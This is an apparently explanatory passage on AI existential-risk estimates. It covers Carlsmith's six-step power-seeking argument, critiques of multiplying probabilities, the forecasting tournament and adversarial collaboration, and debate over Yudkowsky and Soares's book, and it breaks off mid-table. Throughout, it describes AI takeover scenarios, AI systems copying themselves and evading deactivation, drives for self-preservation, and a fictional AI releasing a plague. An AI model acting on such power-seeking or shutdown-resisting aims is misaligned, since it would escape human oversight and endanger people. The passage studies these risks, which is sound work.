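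He found step 3 harder to estimate. He expected it to be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power, but thought it might be much easier to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets. Developers might also find its failures in testing, unless the AI hid them. At step 4 he expected less careful developers to deploy dangerous systems anyway, although people might have learned caution from smaller accidents beforehand. He gave step 5 only 40 percent, because a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of the defeat of humanity. He spent little time on step 6.

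Carlsmith called the result unstable. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that he now put the total above 10 percent, but he did not specify in it which steps had changed.

### Does multiplying steps hide the danger?

Nate Soares thought 5 percent was much too low. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, took a three-step version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix and filled in his own numbers:

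| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed systems disempower humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
| Product | About 5% | 77% |

Carlsmith and Soares disagree only mildly about how likely the AI is to arrive. If it does arrive, Carlsmith's estimates imply a 7 percent chance of catastrophe, and Soares's imply 90 percent.

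Soares suspected that even 77 percent was too low, because he might have failed to correct for what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *The multiple stage fallacy* cites a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50 percent, and arrived at about 2 percent. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 74 percent.

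Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. He says people forget that each probability must assume the earlier stages have already happened, or they remember but don't change their minds enough when they imagine those stages happening. They also overlook other ways of reaching the same result. Finally, they avoid very high probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. If the right figure for each of six stages is 95 percent, the combined probability is 74 percent, but a cautious person who says 80 percent for each will get 26 percent.

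Carlsmith had anticipated all three. His probabilities are conditional, and his three-step version gives the same total as the six-step one. He also accepted that catastrophe could happen without every step, which makes 5 percent a lower bound, and said he would add a percentage point or two for this. Soares's main example was that someone might accidentally release a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy.

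Multiplying conditional probabilities is also mathematically correct, and some events do need many things to happen. Someone who makes a single overall guess can overlook those conditions. Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that he wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy.

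In a small survey, multiplying the probabilities of separate steps gave a lower estimate than asking for the overall risk directly. Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, asked 42 people interested in AI risk for probabilities on an adapted version of Carlsmith's six steps, assuming that someone invents human-level AI. They also directly estimated the chance that out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7 percent, while the average direct estimate was 23.2 percent. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6 and 39.1 percent.

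Multiplication thus lowered the result by about a fifth to a quarter, far too little to turn 77 percent into 5 percent. The true effect could be larger, because the same people answered both kinds of question and may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

### Separate routes to disaster

Soares has a more basic objection to Carlsmith's list of conditions for disaster. He thinks disaster is the default and survival requires many things to go right. A leading developer has to have enough time, researchers have to solve alignment, and managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under intense pressure. Failure at any of these points could be fatal.

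Suppose there are five such points, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of failing. The chance of getting past all five is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent, so the chance of disaster is about 83 percent.

The usual reply is that each route to disaster is a chain of conditions too. If researchers fail to solve alignment, people die only if someone builds and deploys a powerful system and that system defeats every attempt to stop it. If each of the five failures leads to catastrophe only when two further conditions hold, each with a 50 percent chance, the probability of catastrophe by each route drops from 30 percent to 7.5 percent, and the probability of at least one catastrophe drops from 83 percent to 32 percent.

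Small overestimates for individual scenarios also add up. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy that Yudkowsky criticized. If five mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe each have a 5 percent probability, and someone estimates each at 10 percent, their total will be 50 percent instead of 25. The post adds that people rarely add up the probabilities openly. More often they say only that there are many routes, and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

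Soares concedes that the things that have to go right are correlated, because they all depend on how competent humanity is, and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances. He remains pessimistic because he thinks humanity's competence is low, and cites the American government's handling of COVID-19.

People who list the steps to catastrophe and people who list the steps to survival should reach the same answer if they condition properly and leave nothing out, so neither list can show which outcome is the default. The three-step table is more informative because it shows that Soares and Carlsmith disagree about how hard it is to build safe AI and whether people could contain unsafe AI.

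### Steps that rise and fall together

Whether the steps depend on one another can matter more than how many there are. Suppose a catastrophe takes six steps, and each step's true chance is equally likely to be 20 percent or 80 percent, depending on facts that nobody knows yet. The average chance for each step is then 50 percent.

If the six steps are independent and each has an average chance of 50 percent, the average total is 0.5 to the sixth power, or 1.6 percent. Suppose instead that all six chances rise and fall together because they depend on one hidden fact, such as how hard alignment is. Half the time, every step has an 80 percent chance, and the total is 26 percent. The other half, every step has a 20 percent chance, and the total is less than 0.01 percent. The average total is then 13 percent, about eight times as high, although the average for each step is still 50 percent.

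Multiplying conditional probabilities still works in the second case, but the probabilities are no longer all 50 percent. If the first step happens, the hidden fact is more likely to be the bad one, so the chance of the second step rises to 68 percent. The chances of the remaining four steps are about 76, 79, 80 and 80 percent, and the product of all six is 13 percent. A person who keeps answering 50 percent has made the first mistake on Yudkowsky's list.

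Dependence can also lower the total. Carlsmith thought a frightening failure might lead governments to ban certain systems or reach international agreements that would otherwise seem impossible. In that case, a disaster at step 4 would make step 5 less likely.

### The typical case and the average case

In the independent version of the example, the true total can be anywhere from less than 0.01 percent to 26 percent, depending on how many steps turn out to be dangerous. About two times in three, it is 0.4 percent or less. A few very dangerous cases raise the average to 1.6 percent.

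Bates applied this idea to the survey answers, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to explain why people see no signs of alien civilisations. For each of 5,000 simulated worlds, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. About half of the worlds had a risk below 3 percent, and about one in twenty had a risk of 50 percent or more. The plain average was roughly 15 percent.

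The skew arises because a high probability at one step cannot make up for a low one at another. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to about 1.3 percent, and a sixth step that is certain does not raise the total.

Bates's headline figure for the risk is 1.6 percent, which matches the average in the six-step example only by coincidence. It is the geometric mean of the 5,000 results, which is a poor estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the true risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 30 percent, the overall chance of catastrophe is 15.5 percent, the average of the two, but the geometric mean is only 5.5 percent. Bates's better point is that the world may well be much safer than the average suggests, in which case research that shows whether the risk is low or high would be very valuable.

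Even that point assumes that the steps are independent. The simulation can combine an optimist's answer on one step with a pessimist's on the next, producing worlds that no respondent believes in. If the same people tend to be pessimistic throughout, or if one unknown fact affects several steps, there should be more very dangerous worlds and a higher average risk. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

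### What one number leaves out

Even a careful estimate of one scenario can leave out most of the others. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans into five categories, based on whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. They illustrate each category with a story.

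| Who intends to kill | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics. Solar panels replace farmland, and people starve |
| States | Armies of drones respond automatically when a rival crosses a line, and border incidents escalate into a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases a deadly pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff |
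| Individuals | Small groups rehearse killing everyone in simulated worlds, then do it with the help of AI |
| AI systems | AI takes power, builds an economy that does not need people, and uses them as raw material |

The five categories cover every case, since someone either intended to kill or did not. Some events fit more than one. For instance, in the last story, much of humanity dies in a war between supporters and opponents of AI rule before the AI kills the rest. Critch and Tsimerman suggest putting such an event in the first category that fits, but they give no probabilities.

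Carlsmith's 5 percent mostly concerns the last row. He explicitly left out scenarios in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. The story in the first row might not count either, because its robots gain their influence largely by legal means. Growiec and Prettner also concentrate on takeover, and they write that accidents and deliberate misuse make the total risk greater than the one they analyse.

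The calculation could be leaving out a large risk from misuse. Bates's survey asked for the chance that nobody would deliberately give AI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity, and the calculation included only the cases where nobody did. The average answers imply a 27 percent chance that someone would. That is higher than the 18.7 percent for out-of-control AI, although many such attempts might fail.

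Christiano's list covers more of the table. His 9 percent for mass death without a takeover includes war and terrorism, which belong under states, institutions and individuals. But the classification covers only killing, so it leaves out extinction through falling birth rates and futures in which people live on without power or hope. At least 26 of Christiano's 46 percentage points are for outcomes in which most people survive the first ten years.

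### Reading the parts

A breakdown can show that two people disagree differently than their totals suggest. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put his P(doom) at about 12 percent, roughly a quarter of Christiano's 46. But one of Christiano's readers noticed that Buterin also gave at least 9 percent to extinction by 2050. Extinction by that date therefore makes up at least three quarters of Buterin's total, while less than half of Christiano's comes from scenarios in which most people die early, a less severe outcome than extinction. The comparison is loose because the deadlines differ, but the two are much closer on mass death than on doom as a whole, and much of the gap between their totals comes from futures that people survive.

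Dividing an estimate among scenarios also shows how much a given precaution could reduce the risk. If someone found a perfect way to prevent AI takeover, Christiano's 2023 figures would still leave at least a 24 percent chance of an irreversibly damaged future from war, terrorism, dystopia and other causes. The same discovery would remove nearly all of the risk in Carlsmith's figures, but only because he left out the other dangers.

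A chain of steps also shows how its author's estimate should change as events unfold. On Carlsmith's original numbers, the chance of catastrophe rises from 5 percent to 8 percent once the AI in step 1 is feasible, and to 10 percent once people also have strong incentives to build it. If safe versions then prove much harder to build than dangerous ones, it rises to 25 percent. After a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI, it reaches 38 percent.

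## Why do informed experts still disagree, and whose record is better?

People might disagree about AI catastrophe because they have not heard each other's best arguments. The 2022 tournament could not rule this out. Its superforecasters and experts failed to converge after months of debate, but AI was only one of their subjects, and the blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. So in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a smaller group to discuss only AI. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what happened.

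### Eight weeks of debate

The institute recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had each given human extinction from AI by 2100 a probability below 1 percent in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The institute found them through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and expected them to give extinction a probability above 10 percent. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups does not show how far apart experts are in general.

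The sceptics began by reading material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended, and most of them attended three sessions where they could question specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Both groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

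They hardly moved. Accounts of the study quote two pairs of figures, one from the start of the project and one from the end:

| Probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |

The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than most people do. It counted only extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive would probably not count. But the definition does not explain the disagreement, because the medians were still far apart, at 32 percent and 1 percent, when the institute asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

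Even the small shift in the concerned group's estimates had little to do with the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of the six said governments and the public had responded to AI risk better than they expected after the release of GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

The two sides seem to have understood most of each other's arguments. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares makes the same argument in his reply to Carlsmith. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate"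 in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems the better word, since some participants also complained that the other side had misread them.

### What would change their minds

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might explain the disagreement, nearly all about events before 2030. The institute turned 33 of them into quick forecasts, which took about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on four. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if the event happened.

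The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The median concerned participant thought this 25 percent likely, and the median sceptic 1 percent.

Even answering this question would close little of the gap. One pair of participants, a sceptic at 0.2 percent and a concerned researcher at 22.9 percent, start 22.7 points apart. If evaluators find the abilities, the researcher's forecast rises to 30.5 percent and the sceptic's barely changes, leaving them about 30.3 points apart. If evaluators do not find them, the researcher's forecast falls to 19.4 percent and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points. The pair's combined forecasts give about a 22 percent chance that evaluators will find the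 abilities, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, only 5 percent less than before. Most of the expected agreement comes from worried people becoming less worried if nothing alarming happens.

A sceptic with coherent beliefs must also think it unlikely that her estimate will rise many times over. Her estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she now puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, she can think there is at most a 10 percent chance that her estimate will ever reach 1 percent.

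The two groups mostly cared about different events. These are the median estimates of catastrophe by 2100 that participants said they would hold if each event happened by 2030:

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| None assumed (estimates at the start) | 25% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.1% |
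| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 40% | 0.2% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 28% | 1% |

For each group, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered a question about five named researchers (Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) said it would make no difference to them if those researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took a change of mind as a sign of new evidence. If so, each side expects its own people to recognise good evidence and doubts that the other side would.

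Some popular topics mattered little. The median person in either group would not have changed their estimate of catastrophe if the American economy grew 4 percent a year, or if a law required tests before an AI system's release. If world economic growth exceeded 15 percent in a single year by 2070, ten participants said they would raise their estimate, eight said they would lower it and four said they would do neither. Some took such growth as a sign that humans could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was near.

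These conditional estimates are unstable. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37 percent if AI caused two increasingly deadly disasters by 2030. After about an hour on the same question, the median was 17 percent. Concerned participants also often said that particular new policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers and the public were paying attention. The answers are better evidence of what each group finds relevant than of how much anyone's estimate would change.

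### Theory, speed and the burden of proof

Much of the disagreement is over how far to trust a long argument about something that has never happened. The sceptics wanted demonstrations, so theoretical arguments for danger had not alarmed them and a theoretical solution to alignment would not have reassured them. The concerned experts replied that past cases are a poor guide to something so new, which leaves little to use except theory.

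One such theory is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The concerned thought that many goals would therefore bring a powerful AI into conflict with people. The sceptics accepted that this could happen but saw no good reason to think it likely. Some argued that deception and violence have serious drawbacks, and that an AI trained on human data would probably absorb human values.

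They also disagreed about speed. The sceptics expected delays at every stage, from research breakthroughs to capable robots to businesses adopting the technology. The concerned expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, so that much more powerful systems would follow quickly. They also thought an AI could act in the world through people and computers, without robots.

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that humans, a species hundreds of thousands of years old, would die out within a century, while the concerned thought it extraordinary to claim that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves.

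One commenter on the institute's summary argued that the burden of proof falls on the concerned, because nobody has ever built superintelligence or a technology that could kill everyone. People who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will come, so they may make long arguments because their position requires them, not because they like theory. Another commenter agreed but thought this did not help the concerned, since long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that does not persuade people selected for predicting well is probably not good enough. This commenter also suspected that the concerned are more prone to bias, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

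The second commenter has a point about long arguments, but the sceptics' low numbers also depend on a long argument. Several of them multiplied the steps that extinction would require, as Carlsmith did. No one has established whether the concerned trust long arguments on other subjects, which Rosenberg and colleagues list as a question for future research. If the concerned trust such arguments only about AI, the charge of special pleading becomes stronger.

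### Near agreement over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer on a broader question about a longer period. The institute asked for the probability that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years. These included extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
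|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The rows do not add up exactly because each is a median of separate answers, but the groups' expectations clearly differ. By these figures, if the world reaches 2100 without such an outcome, the concerned see only about a 6 percent chance of one in the following centuries. The sceptics still see a chance of roughly a quarter to a third. The concerned seem to think humanity faces one dangerous transition, while the sceptics expect a slower danger that lasts much longer.

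Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The concerned put the chance at 88 percent and the sceptics at 90 percent. But the median date they gave for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected many important tasks to still need people. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4 percent for the concerned.

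So part of the dispute over catastrophe by 2100 is about timing. But the agreement over a thousand years is weaker than it looks, because it covers outcomes much milder than extinction. The sceptics also took the risk seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Are the unconcerned just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* offers a simpler explanation for low concern. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. Experts in the second saw AI as an agent that humans might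 not be able to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

About 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78). But 43 percent thought that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Many experts in Field's survey did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. About 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21 percent, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than from disagreement with it.

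The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Concern may also lead to familiarity, because people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers are the clearest case. They strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated, and although they made up only about a tenth of the sample, they alone could account for much of the correlation. Field also acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

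Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most were unfamiliar with the name of the theory that predicts this.

Field tested the effect of information directly by randomly giving each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news story about AI that did not mention existential risk. None clearly changed people's views. But the readings took only a few minutes, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

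The adversarial collaboration is a harder test of Field's explanation. Its sceptics spent weeks on the arguments and could describe instrumental convergence, yet their median estimate was still 0.12 percent at the end, so unfamiliarity cannot explain their position. It might still explain the views of some machine-learning researchers, who are a separate group.

### Who has forecast better so far?

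If argument cannot settle the matter, perhaps accuracy can. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
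|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters expected AI to win an Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who found that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH between 2021 and 2023.

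For each of the four results, the experts gave the actual outcome between about two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the results may be little stronger as evidence in the experts' favour than one of them alone, because all four depend largely on how fast language models improved. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1.

These results are also about capability, and someone who correctly predicts that AI will win a mathematics medal can still be wrong that it will kill people. The results bear on catastrophe mainly through timing. Several sceptics gave low estimates partly because they thought 2100 was too soon for dangerous AI, and faster progress weakens that reason. It does not affect their doubts about whether AI would have dangerous goals or whether people would fail to stop it.

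Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The experts made better forecasts on AI, but on climate technology both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, experts expected 0.60 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect fast progress in it, and in AI that expectation happened to be closer to the truth.

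Both groups easily outperformed educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. This gives the sceptics some support, since expecting slow change usually works well, although it worked badly for them on AI.

The institute also found that the most accurate participants did not hold distinctive views about long-run risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. These scores therefore give no reason to prefer a 1 percent estimate or a 20 percent estimate, though the two may not be equally good. With only 38 questions, many of them about slow trends or unlikely events, the scores could also have missed a real difference in skill.

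### Whom to believe

The main argument for deferring to superforecasters is that they have shown skill with probabilities. They also have less of a personal stake in AI being dangerous, and in 2023 they listened at length to the other side. They are known to beat ordinary forecasters and the public, but there is much less evidence that they beat experts. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Misha Yagudin and colleagues at the research consultancy Arb found surprisingly few studies of the question. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3 percent.

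A widely repeated claim that superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts by 30 percent also turned out to be wrong. The study behind it combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. Its formula gave some people more weight and pushed the result towards 0 or 1, and these adjustments may account for much of the advantage.

There is more reason to trust experts on questions that require technical knowledge. Yagudin and colleagues thought, with only 40 percent confidence, that expertise could help substantially in a field as complex as machine learning, and later results on AI progress are consistent with this. In the adversarial collaboration, some sceptics admitted that they were far outside their field when forecasting hardware costs. But someone can know how a model works without knowing how governments will react to it, and safety researchers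 are self-selected.

It seems reasonable, then, to give experts more weight on how fast AI will improve, and to give neither group special authority on whether it will cause a catastrophe. Another option is to combine forecasts, since the tournament's median forecast was far more accurate than a typical individual's. But that result comes from short-run questions, and combining two camps this far apart would still leave people arguing about how much weight to give each.

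Suppose a reader assumes that one of the 2023 groups' final medians is correct, either the concerned group's 20 percent or the sceptics' 0.12 percent. If she thinks each group is equally likely to be right, her own estimate is about 10 percent. If she gives the sceptics a 90 percent chance of being right, her estimate is 2.1 percent, nearly 18 times the sceptics' median. To get below 1 percent, she would have to be more than 95 percent sure that the sceptics are right. To get above 15 percent, she would have to be about 75 percent sure that the concerned group is right. The forecasting record so far does not justify that much trust in either group.

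## Can near-certainty of catastrophe be justified?

A few people hold credences far above the concerned group's 20 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI, according to Jakub Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain their confidence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Several of the book's sharpest critics share much of their worry but reject near-certainty, which here means a credence of about 95 percent or more.

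Yudkowsky's own estimate is unclear. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares correct Hinton, who had attributed a figure of 99.999 percent to him, and call that "an insane degree of confidence". Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99 percent sure of an existential catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment. Harms adds that Yudkowsky does not endorse any such figure. Roose's 99.5 percent is a much bolder claim, because it has to account for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in his lifetime.

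### Predicting the end without the path

The argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers start with billions of numbers, called weights, and an automatic process adjusts them until the system does well on its training tasks. Engineers do not write the rules that a chatbot follows, and nobody can read the finished weights and see how the system will behave.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things. A chess program wants to win in this sense, because it steers towards a win whatever its opponent does. But the system may end up wanting something other than what its makers intended. In one of their examples, an AI that learns to paint a barn red might want smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, any of which would produce the same red barn in training.

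A much smarter system would find new ways to satisfy such tastes, and the authors expect that few of those ways would leave room for people. Even without malice, it would have reason to kill people, since they use resources it could put to other purposes and might build a rival to it. They think humanity could no more stop it than a cavalry regiment from 1825 could stop a modern army. The first serious failure would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it and try again.

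The authors do not claim to know how this would happen. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, they compare facing a superintelligence to playing against Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than they are. To predict Stockfish's moves, a person would have to play at least as well as Stockfish, but anyone can predict that it will win. They argue that the smarter a superintelligence is, the harder it is to predict its actions in the real world, and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

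The chess comparison is sound as a point about probability. Many different games end in the same loss, so an observer can predict the result much more confidently than any single move. But the comparison supports only part of the argument. Chess players know that Stockfish's programmers built it to win, whereas the goals of a superintelligence are the main thing in dispute.

The comparison also assumes that both sides start on equal terms, but no player can checkmate with a bare king. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses chess programs to make a similar point, that superintelligence is not omnipotence. Its author suspects that physics allows so few ways to produce energy that a superintelligence would use one humans had at least considered.

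### The premises

In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper separates three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares defend at length from two that they barely defend:

| Premise | In the book | Piper's view |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to | Explicit | Right |
| It would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect | Explicit | Uncertain, both before and after reading |
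| All existing plans to prevent this will fail | Explicit | Unproven |
| Nobody can soon build superintelligence without giving it long-term goals | Implicit | Needs a proper defence |
| Waiting for more warning signs makes no sense | Implicit | Unproven |

Piper accepts the first premise partly because she is a parent. She compares people trying to trick a superintelligence to small children trying to deceive adults, who can't tell which clues will give them away, such as the superglue on their hands. She thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is over the fourth premise, because many people imagine a much better ChatGPT rather than something with its own plans. But she admits that companies are trying hard to build AI that acts independently. The fifth premise is about what people should do, and someone could accept it while putting the risk at only 10 percent.

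### The claim in the text and the claim on the cover

Yudkowsky and Soares qualify their title in the text. They write that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with roughly the present understanding of AI.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris is sympathetic to the qualified claim but objects that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between it and the unqualified one. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he describes two assumptions that would lead from the qualified claim to the unqualified one. The first is that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, perhaps because it will arrive soon. He doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this, since they take no position on dates. The second is that even if the world is very different by then, with powerful AI in wide use and far more experienced researchers,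 the outcome will be the same. Shlegeris thinks they make this second assumption, give almost no argument for it, and are wrong.

Kraus finds a similar gap in the book's story about Sable, a fictional AI that takes over the world. When Sable arrives, there are no meaningful AI regulations, its makers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects AI when Sable starts a plague that lasts for years. Kraus thinks these assumptions are unrealistic today and would be even less plausible by the time anyone had built such a capable system.

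Raemon (2025), in *The title is reasonable*, replies that people should judge a title by the claim that the text defends. Raemon also reads "anything like" present techniques broadly, and thinks steady progress at current rates would not be enough to produce techniques that fall outside it. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, answers in the comments that the authors defend a narrow claim when challenged and otherwise rely on a broad one. He expects that by the time of superintelligence, AI systems will have done so much research that developers will be using quite different methods. Another commenter finds little comfort in that, since the new methods might be worse. They might be, but that possibility justifies worry rather than near-certainty.

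### The critics' own numbers

The philosopher William MacAskill reviewed the book briefly on Twitter, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered him in *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In a comment on that reply, MacAskill describes the risk of AI takeover as "high, but not extremely high", between 1 and 40 percent. He says he has elsewhere put existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 percent, depending on the definition.

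A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reached a lower figure by listing five ways to avoid catastrophe and giving each a percentage chance of working if the earlier ones failed. Harms, who wrote a long rebuttal, reproduces the list.

| Way to avoid catastrophe | Chance it works | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
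| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| Alarming near-misses lead people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI cannot defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The 2.6 percent covers only misaligned AI. The blogger puts the chance of disaster by other routes, such as people misusing AI, at about 8 percent. Harms objects that the first and fourth ways do not contradict the book, because people who refuse to build superintelligence, or who ban it after a scare, are doing what its authors recommend. Without those two ways, the blogger's numbers give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 7 percent. That is still far from the book's conclusion, and nearly all of the remaining difference is about alignment.

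Clara Collier's objection, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, is that the authors never justify their account of how superintelligence will arrive. The critics therefore reject different things:

| Critic | If built with anything like present methods, everyone dies | If built at all, everyone dies |
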